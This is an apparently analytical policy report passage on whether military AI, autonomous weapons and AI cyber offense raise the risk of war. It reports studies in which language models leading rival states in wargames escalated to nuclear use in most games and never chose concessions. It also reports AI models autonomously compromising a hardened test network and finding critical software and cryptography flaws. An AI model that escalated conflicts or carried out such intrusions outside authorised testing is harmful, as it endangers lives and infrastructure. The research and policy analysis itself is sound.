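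In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each, two models led rival nuclear superpowers. Every turn, each model forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

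At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of its eight matches against other models. Payne suggests that training taught it to avoid escalation, but only up to a point. He acknowledges that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

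He also built accidents into the games. Occasionally the program replaced a model's move with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of nuclear action and an accident raised it to all-out war. A decision-maker that has escalated that far has little room for error, even if it wants to avoid all-out war.

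### Why a newer test found so little nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues got less alarming results from their benchmark. They asked eight American and Chinese models for single recommendations, with no opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

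Part of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent arises because the first figure is per move and the second is per game. His games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, a little under half of such games would contain at least one. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models, an opponent who also escalates, or rules under which somebody has to win.

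*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some evidence that the rules matter. League and Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models lead two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The countries avoided war, and did so again after the analysts gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when that country had an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms.

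These results come from only a few runs of each version. The players could also write their own moves, whereas players in Payne's games chose from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the menu separately. Repeating a single setup many times would not solve the problem, because the same bias would affect every run.

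Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Language models learn from published text, and strategists have published far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public material would learn a distorted picture of how leaders behave. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation if the same models escalate only after someone gives them a goal.

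Small changes to the question can also alter the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models played the same fictional contest over a resource in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In the group's own benchmark, the models tested chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies.

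### Delegation and narrow weapons

Whatever causes the escalation, these studies are a strong argument against letting a language model decide how to respond in a crisis. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some tries but not others. A general who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency alone would not be enough, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

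Even if people keep control of nuclear launches, as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form, models could influence their decisions by summarizing intelligence or drafting the options that leaders see. Models could also influence arms control. In the benchmark's arms-control scenarios, two models declined to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. But when Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed choices in a small sample, all 14 answers that rejected them proposed conditional cooperation. The yes-or-no format had overstated the models' opposition to agreements.

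This research provides little evidence about narrow weapons. A program that guides a drone or recognizes a tank does not decide whether a country should threaten nuclear war. Its dangers come from misidentified targets, fast reactions and the orders that people give it, and the language-model studies test these only through Payne's artificial accidents. Panda and Reddie add that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would lead a real war.

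Whether these results matter for channeling depends on which systems a treaty still allows. The MIRI draft would forbid countries to train new models as large as most of those tested, although armies could presumably keep using old ones. Under Aguirre's much higher cap or *AI 2040: Plan A*, armed forces could still put a general model in a command post, and the risk of bad advice in a crisis would remain. A strict treaty would therefore reduce this danger, which critics of channeling sometimes attribute to narrow military AI.

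### Why the results differ

The results of the experiments with human participants conflict less than they first appear to. Lin-Greenberg and the survey by Kreps and Schneider both examined responses to a single incident, after which people had time to think. Losing a drone or a computer network gave them less reason to retaliate. The RAND game covered a whole conflict in which machines acted before people could show that restraint. In the nuclear game, a hidden weakness gave one side an opportunity that might soon disappear.

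All of these effects could occur in one crisis. Two navies might lose dozens of drones over several weeks without much anger on either side. If an automated defense system then mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone and shot it down, people would die, and each navy's machines might already be returning fire. A government that believed it could disable the other's nuclear command would have another reason not to wait. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues similarly that hacking can relieve pressure in some political conditions and set off a larger fight in others.

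The evidence for restraint comes from experiments with remotely controlled drones and cyberattacks on civilian targets, in which people chose the response. The evidence of danger comes from automated reactions and attacks on nuclear command. An agreement that permitted competition in the first group but limited the second would fit these findings better than one that left every narrow system open, though it would be harder to verify.

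It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real leaders. Lin-Greenberg notes that a wargame's low stakes and compressed schedule may make players take more risks than they otherwise would. His players had military experience, but elected leaders would probably think more about public opinion than they did. In the nuclear game, 71 percent of players were American, and only about one in six said they had nuclear expertise. Neither game can show how Chinese leaders would react to an American drone or a suspected attack on their command network.

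These games are also poorly suited to measuring flash escalation. Lin-Greenberg's teams and those in the nuclear game responded to a written scenario, with no live opponent. This made the teams easy to compare but ruled out the rapid exchange of moves that critics fear most. The RAND game let the fighting develop, but it had no comparison version in which people kept control of every weapon.

None of these experiments varied whether the countries had agreed to stop racing toward general AI, so they cannot measure how much channeling would change the chance of war, which is also the main gap in the surveys and forecasts. A closer test would give every team the same drones and cyber tools, tell half of them that a ban on general AI was holding and the other half that the race was still on, and have the teams play each other.

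## Accidents and fast escalation in automated weapons

Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air defenses that can pick out and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. These systems have killed friendly pilots by mistake, but none has started a war. Critics of channeling worry that two rivals could build far more autonomous weapons, give them more freedom to attack and station them close to each other.

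### How two machines could start a fight

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how flash escalation might happen. Two rivals in a severe crisis have drone swarms close to each other. A sensor on one side mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions and swerves toward the enemy. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond, and waiting might mean losing the whole swarm, so it fires. The other side's software detects a real attack and fires back. Each reply gives the other side more reason to shoot, and the fighting may spread before any officer has worked out how it began.

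Neither side can rehearse how its automated weapons will interact with the other's, because neither has the other's software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds that an enemy can exploit a predictable system. Armies therefore have good reason to keep their programs secret, which makes surprises more likely.

Ordinary software has already escalated this way. In April 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

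An exchange of attacks between two automated systems can escalate even if one side's software replies with less force than it receives. Suppose one side answers each attack with a times the force it has just met, and the other side with b times. Each full round then multiplies the fighting by a × b, so the fighting grows if a × b is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. To use invented numbers, if one side replies with 10 percent less force than it received and the other with 30 percent more, the product is 1.17. After 30 rounds, which might take a minute, the fighting is about 110 times as heavy as it was at the start.

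The harm also depends on how long the weapons run before someone can stop them. If a weapon needs a person's approval before each attack, that person can stop a faulty weapon early. If a person only watches and can interrupt, the fault continues until that person notices it, understands it and acts. If nobody is watching, the weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Scharre also warns that weapons running the same software could all fail in the same way at once.

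### From a skirmish to a war

Several more things would have to go wrong before a minute-long skirmish between machines became a war. Both sides would need autonomous weapons within reach of each other, with permission to fire. Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation does not happen against an enemy without such weapons. The weapons would also need enough range and ammunition to do serious harm before anyone intervened.

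Leaders then have to decide to keep fighting once they learn what has happened. Unless a government has automated its nuclear launch, people still make that decision. Lin-Greenberg's players treated the loss of a drone as minor but wanted airstrikes after losing a crew, so the decision depends heavily on whether anyone has died. Leaders would also be more willing to continue if they thought the first shots were deliberate or feared losing something essential.

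Nuclear forces are the most worrying example. Swarms could attack missile launchers, command posts, antennas and sensors, and Altmann and Sauer think they may also put missile submarines at greater risk. Even if an attacker doubted such a strike would work, the possibility would make the other side nervous. A fast fight between automated weapons near these forces could make a government feel, as Jervis describes, that it must strike before it loses the ability to.

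### A market crash, two shootdowns and a false alarm

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. Federal regulators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had reacted by driving prices down further. Other researchers disputed this explanation, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined, and that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

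An automatic five-second halt in trading of one important futures contract helped to end the crash, and prices began to recover soon afterward. In June 2010 regulators approved five-minute pauses for large stocks whose prices moved too sharply, and later refined the system. These halts did not remove the underlying problem. Altmann and Sauer reported in 2017 that small crashes and interventions were still happening every day.

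The 2010 crash is good evidence that competing programs can produce an outcome that almost none of their owners wanted. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and exchanges canceled many of the most absurd trades after the crash, but no authority can freeze two armies or reverse a death. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack such fail-safes. However, a trading program can act thousands of times a second, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and may be able to attack only once.

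The Patriot, an American air defense system, caused two fatal accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24 a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed, a weakness the Army knew about from exercises. A human operator approved the shot, as the system required, and the jet's crew died. An Army investigation later criticized Patriot units for "trusting the system without question."

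After that, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On April 2 one of them falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready," apparently without realizing that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The missile it launched hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

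These two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the eleven Patriot engagements in the war, but they were a tiny fraction of the 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A Pentagon panel estimated that the 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million encounters, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Two rival forces that watched each other every day for years would also have millions of encounters.

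The Patriot accidents show that machines misidentify targets and that operators may approve the mistake. They are weak evidence about escalation, because the victims were from Britain and the US Navy, which had no reason to retaliate, and no enemy system was shooting back. Mistakenly shooting down a Chinese aircraft would be more dangerous, even if only one automated weapon were involved.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, did involve rivals. A new warning system indicated that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to report any attack to headquarters. He reasoned that the United States would never begin a nuclear war with just five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

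It is uncertain whether Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war, though people often tell the story that way. The introduction to Scharre's 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez says that a report would almost certainly have led to retaliation, but Scharre's earlier study says more cautiously that nobody knows what headquarters would have done. The case still shows the value of a person who can bring outside knowledge to a strange warning. But a supervisor of two drone swarms might have only seconds to think, while Petrov had minutes and was watching a warning system that could not fire anything.

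| Case | Opposing programs reacted to each other | Events moved too fast for people | People died | Rival states were involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market crash, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No | No, though there were only minutes to decide | No | Yes |

No known case has combined all four ingredients, so a flash war remains a prediction. The prediction is reasonable because each ingredient has appeared in at least one case, but these cases cannot show how likely all four are to occur together.

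### What the weapons have done in Ukraine and Iran

Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends partly on the definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments have not agreed on one. India, Japan and Singapore would count only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Most other states think selecting a target already includes identifying it, but the three countries fear that leaving out "identify" would extend the definition to ordinary guided missiles.

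Drones have changed the war in Ukraine. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that tens of thousands were on the front lines, but that most were flown remotely by people and did not work together as swarms. Some have software that keeps them on course for the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. If an operator has already chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense that matters here.

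Claims about full autonomy are harder to check. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is campaigning for a treaty, and its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the weapons as already a reality and spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a more limited claim by activists, that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few instances but not widely. Neither document gives details of a particular strike. Such details will often be missing, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. Manufacturers may also exaggerate what their products can do, while armies may want to hide what theirs can do.

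According to a policy paper by ARI, an American advocacy group, news reports indicate that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude was used inside the Maven Smart System, which sorts through intelligence and suggests targets. This helped American forces find and strike targets faster than human analysts could have alone. People still decided what to attack, so these reports describe AI-assisted targeting, not autonomous weapons.

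The paper also mentions targeting errors in the campaign. In March, a group of senators demanded answers about the bombing of a school and other civilian deaths. ARI relies on press reports and does not show that software caused any particular error. It says it is unclear whether analysts had the ability and capacity to properly check the system's recommendations.

The wars in Ukraine and Iran have not tested flash escalation. Ukraine and Russia have fought mainly with drones that people control, and the reports from Iran concern only one side's software. That software reportedly included Claude, which is a general model, so the Iran campaign is a poor guide to a world in which armies have only narrow systems.

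### Why the danger might be tolerable

Small drones have physical limits that computer programs do not. Altmann and Sauer, who want a ban, acknowledge that the smallest have little power on board and can carry a few hundred grams at most. Larger aircraft can carry them closer to a target, but those aircraft are easier to detect and shoot down. Nets, fences and trained hunting birds may stop some of the drones that get through. A failure would usually be local. If a hundred small drones attacked the wrong target, it could be terrible for the people there, but the drones could not build more drones or prevent anyone from switching off the next hundred.

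Automation may also reduce some kinds of error. Supporters hope that a machine, which feels no fear and need not protect itself, could wait longer before returning fire and distinguish civilians from soldiers more reliably. ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automatic target recognition improving accuracy, though in a supporting role. These gains depend on conditions similar to those in the training data. A model trained on aerial pictures of Houston would do poorly in the different landscapes of Germany or Russia, and its errors might come without warning.

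Drones may make some attacks harder. Soldiers in Ukraine report that they cannot gather for an assault because drones overhead would see them, which is one reason the front line has moved so little. Before Russia invaded, American satellites and other intelligence revealed its preparations in time to warn European governments. AI could improve such surveillance and deprive an attacker of surprise. Scharre does not think this settles whether AI makes war more likely, partly because rivals would still find it hard to judge who was stronger.

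Supporters can also cite the roughly four decades that automated weapons have been in service without starting a war, but this record offers only limited reassurance. Scharre notes that armed forces have rarely used their air defenses in automatic mode during conflicts. No two major powers have yet confronted each other with largely automated forces, and even twenty such confrontations without a war would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk as high as 14 percent each time.

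### Cheaper force, wider spread and nominal supervision

Altmann and Sauer worry about deliberate attacks as well as accidental ones. Drones keep a country's soldiers out of danger, which makes force politically easier to use, especially in a democracy. They can also be cheap, and a swarm can attack from many directions at once. Any one of these features might change little, but together they give an advantage to the side that attacks first. A permitted race could therefore lead to more small wars even if no machine malfunctioned.

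The weapons would also be hard to keep within a few countries. Altmann and Sauer count two states developing armed drones in 2001 and ten in 2016. Hamas, Hezbollah and the Islamic State have used armed drones too. Adding crude autonomy takes little more than a program that recognizes a simple pattern and fires. Software is easy to copy and steal, so an advanced military would probably not keep its lead for long.

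Wider access can also help a weaker country defend itself. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. But a treaty between the United States and China would not bind the groups and smaller states that acquired the same tools.

Human supervision is likely to weaken as the pace of fighting increases. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in fields such as cyber and electronic warfare that move faster than people can react. He conceded that this might change if a rival delegated more to machines. Each side might prefer to keep people in charge but remove them because it expects the other side to do so. Jamming adds to the pressure because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must act alone or become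 useless. ARI considers this the strongest military argument for autonomy, but nobody can correct the drone's mistakes once contact is lost.

These pressures exist without any treaty on general AI. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy already calls for adopting AI at "wartime speed." Only the danger that channeling would add counts against it, but that danger could be large. Scharre estimates that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defense budget, so if a treaty sent even a modest share of the private money now behind general AI into autonomous weapons, the field could grow several times over.

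### Halts and human approval

The United States or China could make its own weapons less likely to escalate without an agreement, by limiting how many shots a swarm fires, how far it travels or how long it runs before a person must restart it. In the earlier calculation, a side facing a rival that replies with 30 percent more force can keep the exchange from growing if its own replies stay below about 77 percent of what it receives. But that side would start at a disadvantage if the attack turned out to be real, so commanders might switch such limits off in a crisis, when they matter most.

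A limit would put each side at less of a disadvantage if both observed it. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to keep swarms apart or to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any state with these weapons would give up the capability. Their doubt is more convincing for swarms in general than for nuclear targets, since both countries benefit if neither has to fear for its second-strike force. Scharre thinks a complete ban is unrealistic. He would like something similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets, but says there is no good way to pause the fighting in a war.

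Altmann and Sauer suggest sealed recorders that store what a weapon's sensors detected and what its operators ordered, because the software itself is difficult to inspect. After a suspicious strike, the owner would give the encrypted records to an international body. The records could show whether a person had approved the attack and might help prove that it was an accident, but they would come too late to stop the first exchange of fire.

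Human approval is the most popular safeguard, but a person who approves everything adds little safety. ARI proposes that Congress guarantee operators at least five seconds before a lethal autonomous attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt. The rule is better than nothing, but an operator who spent five seconds on each decision could approve 720 targets an hour. It might not have prevented the first Patriot accident, because the operator had a chance to refuse but trusted the machine. Training, an independent source of information and a workload that leaves time to question the system probably matter more than the number of seconds.

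### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement addresses the worst possible outcome, but it has no inspections or penalties. It also sets no limit on either country's use of AI in warning systems or in advising its leaders. Soviet leaders had not handed over the launch decision in 1983, so the Soviet Union would have complied, but the false alarm would still have happened.

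Donald Trump and Xi appear to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of the meeting. He said both leaders agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding.

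The new understanding covers conventional as well as nuclear operations, but Bessent did not say what makes an operation major or what a person must do to be involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Flash escalation would probably begin with something minor, such as one drone firing at another. On a natural reading of Bessent's words, both countries could let their machines return fire without breaking the promise.

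In the third step, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in Geneva on November 21, 2026, to draw up rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. The decision itself places no new limit on any weapon, and any one country can block the instrument because it requires consensus.

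*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker overnight. The word "negotiate" was replaced with "elaborate" after Russia objected to it, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

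Supporters of stronger rules could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not require consensus, or write a treaty outside the UN, as governments did for land mines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China never joined those two treaties, and a ban on autonomous weapons that did not include these countries would do little to prevent a clash between their forces.

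Bruun and colleagues report growing support at the Geneva talks for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Those laws mainly protect civilians and limit suffering. Good rules of this kind could save many lives, but they would not necessarily make a crisis safer. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could already operate lawfully in some places without civilians, such as under the sea. A swarm that attacked only warships and submarines might obey every humanitarian rule and still start a war between nuclear powers.

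## Cyber offense: a restrained record and rising capability

Rival states have broken into each other's computers for more than two decades, and nobody has traced a war to such an attack. Autonomous weapons have no comparable record, so cyber offense provides the best real-world evidence for channeling. But most of that evidence comes from years when a serious attack took skilled people weeks or months. In 2026 an AI system could break into a well-protected test network for less than $200.

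### Two decades of attacks

Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each operation was a whole campaign, and some involved thousands of separate intrusions. Of these operations, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions, such as temporarily knocking a bank's website offline, and 35 aimed to damage or destroy part of the victim's network. Only eleven of the 272 won even a temporary political concession, and in all eleven the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

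In about two-thirds of the cases, the victim made no known cyber response within a year. The table compares the other responses with the operations that provoked them. Nothing in the data scored above 6 for severity, on a scale that runs up to 10. A score of 7 or more would mean deaths and lasting damage to a whole country.

| Severity of the operation | Operations | No cyber response | Milder response | Equal response | More severe response |
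|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 101 | 79 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Valeriano and Jensen write that responses were rarely more severe than the original attack. Only one of the 67 serious operations, those rated 4 or higher, drew a more severe response. But when victims of milder attacks responded, they went further than the attacker about half the time. These escalations stopped well short of lasting harm. States also responded more often when the damage was greater. Espionage drew a cyber response 28 percent of the time, disruption 34 percent and destructive attacks 49 percent.

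The caution in these figures partly reflects American policy. Of the 35 responses rated 4 or higher, the United States made 25, after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. In 2012 President Obama issued a secret directive that required several agencies to review each offensive operation and was meant to keep the effects limited and nonlethal. In 2018 President Trump gave the military more freedom to attack, and US Cyber Command announced a strategy of stopping hackers on their own networks before they struck. Valeriano and Jensen warned that rivals would see this as aggression and that a spiral of escalation could follow. No known cyberattack has set off a war since then, so the restraint has lasted through at least one loosening of the rules.

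The data exclude undiscovered operations and cover only responses made through computer networks. Armed responses are rare. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

### Hacking as a release valve

Valeriano and Jensen think cyber operations can act as a "release valve" in a crisis because they let an angry government act without using force. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan make a similar argument in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023). A victim can ignore a secret attack without looking weak, and the damage is usually temporary. A leader can therefore use a cyberattack to show displeasure while signaling a wish to avoid war. A serious attack also takes a long time to prepare, so the victim can seldom respond immediately with a bigger one.

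In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved airstrikes, called them off, and reportedly had American hackers attack Iranian military computers instead. The crisis passed, but the drone had no crew, and Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that this alone would have made restraint easier.

Valeriano and Jensen's own example is weaker. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, a wave of cyberattacks disrupted the websites of Turkish banks and government offices. They consider this better than a Russian missile strike on Turkish bases. But Russia also bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, so hacking did not replace force.

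Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the most famous case of restraint. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, before researchers discovered it in 2010. Its makers designed it to damage only equipment like that at Natanz, so it spread to many thousands of other computers without harming them. Iran did not respond with force, but hackers linked to Iran later disrupted the websites of American banks and erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials reportedly hoped that Stuxnet would make Israel less likely to bomb the plant. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025, so at best Stuxnet delayed the violence by some years.

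In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a data-destroying program, against Ukraine. Within hours it had also crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and many other firms around the world, and it reached Russia's own state oil company. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Western governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges, not force. Supporters of channeling can point out that even the most expensive cyberattack in history did not lead to a wider war. But most of the victims had no part in the conflict, and the attackers had lost control of their weapon.

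This calm may come partly from the weakness of the weapons. Valeriano and Jensen themselves argue that states use aggressive cyberattacks sparingly because such attacks seldom work. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks did far less damage than its missiles. Better weapons could end the restraint if weakness is the main reason for it, but would matter less if governments simply don't want a war. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives some support to the second explanation. The agency expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals.

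### What AI can now attack

The best public measurement of the new capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI and an American security firm spent five months building and securing the network, and left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the target systems in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

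Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts at $168 each.

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. In February, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate in November 2025 was eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

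The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that nobody was watching the network or responding to the intruder. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's protections, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But a larger budget or a human expert guiding the model might have improved the results.

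In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. The tests are strong evidence that attacks on ordinary companies are getting easier, but weak evidence about attacks on military networks with expert defenders, which matter most for a war between great powers.

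Both Astra models are general-purpose systems, so the danger from cyber offense under a treaty depends heavily on where negotiators set the training limit and how much of their cyber ability engineers can put into smaller, specialized models.

### A flaw in most of the web

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that PHP's developers released fixes on October 21, 2026. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

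By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. In *Cybersecurity awareness will continue until it improves*, a blog post for the security firm runZero, todb (2026) still counted the episode among the month's "black swan" events. Defenders had the advantage because friendly researchers found the flaws first and reported them. If a state's hackers had made the same discovery, they could have kept it secret and gained access to much of the web.

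### The dispute over cryptography

In another case, American AI companies found the flaws. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to newer encryption because the companies had disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the NSA's notice described "a significant threat." But in a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes falling cryptocurrency prices and confusion even among security experts.

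The New York Times then reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the two had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the newest encryption standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

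The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument because a third could do the same. The NSA's reported request also had a rationale, since a weakness is less likely to leak if fewer people know of it, and the world needs time to replace its encryption. Replacement also cannot protect encrypted messages that a spy agency has already copied and can read once it has the method.

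Other governments have a reason to worry either way, because the NSA tries to read foreign secrets as well as protect American ones. A Chinese official could easily suspect that the United States had gained a way to read Chinese messages, and no public statement from two American companies would remove that suspicion.

### How stronger attacks could end the restraint

The worst danger involves nuclear weapons. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, every team that used nuclear weapons had a cyber weapon that could block the rival's launch. Better AI makes it more plausible that a government will have such a weapon, or will believe that its rival has one. An attacker might also interfere with nuclear forces by accident. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the physicist James Acton argued that nuclear and conventional forces share many systems. American satellites that watch for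 nuclear missiles, for example, can also detect conventional ones. A country fighting a conventional war against the United States would have good reason to hack those satellites, and the Americans might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

Victims may also be unable to tell what an intruder wants. Someone who can secretly copy files from a power company's control network can often shut it down too. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. AI would let each side keep such access to many more networks at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a government mistakes one in a hundred serious intrusions for the start of a war. With five intrusions a year, the yearly chance of at least one such mistake is about 5 percent,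 but with fifty it is about 39 percent. Accidental intrusions add to the confusion, as when several companies' models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026.

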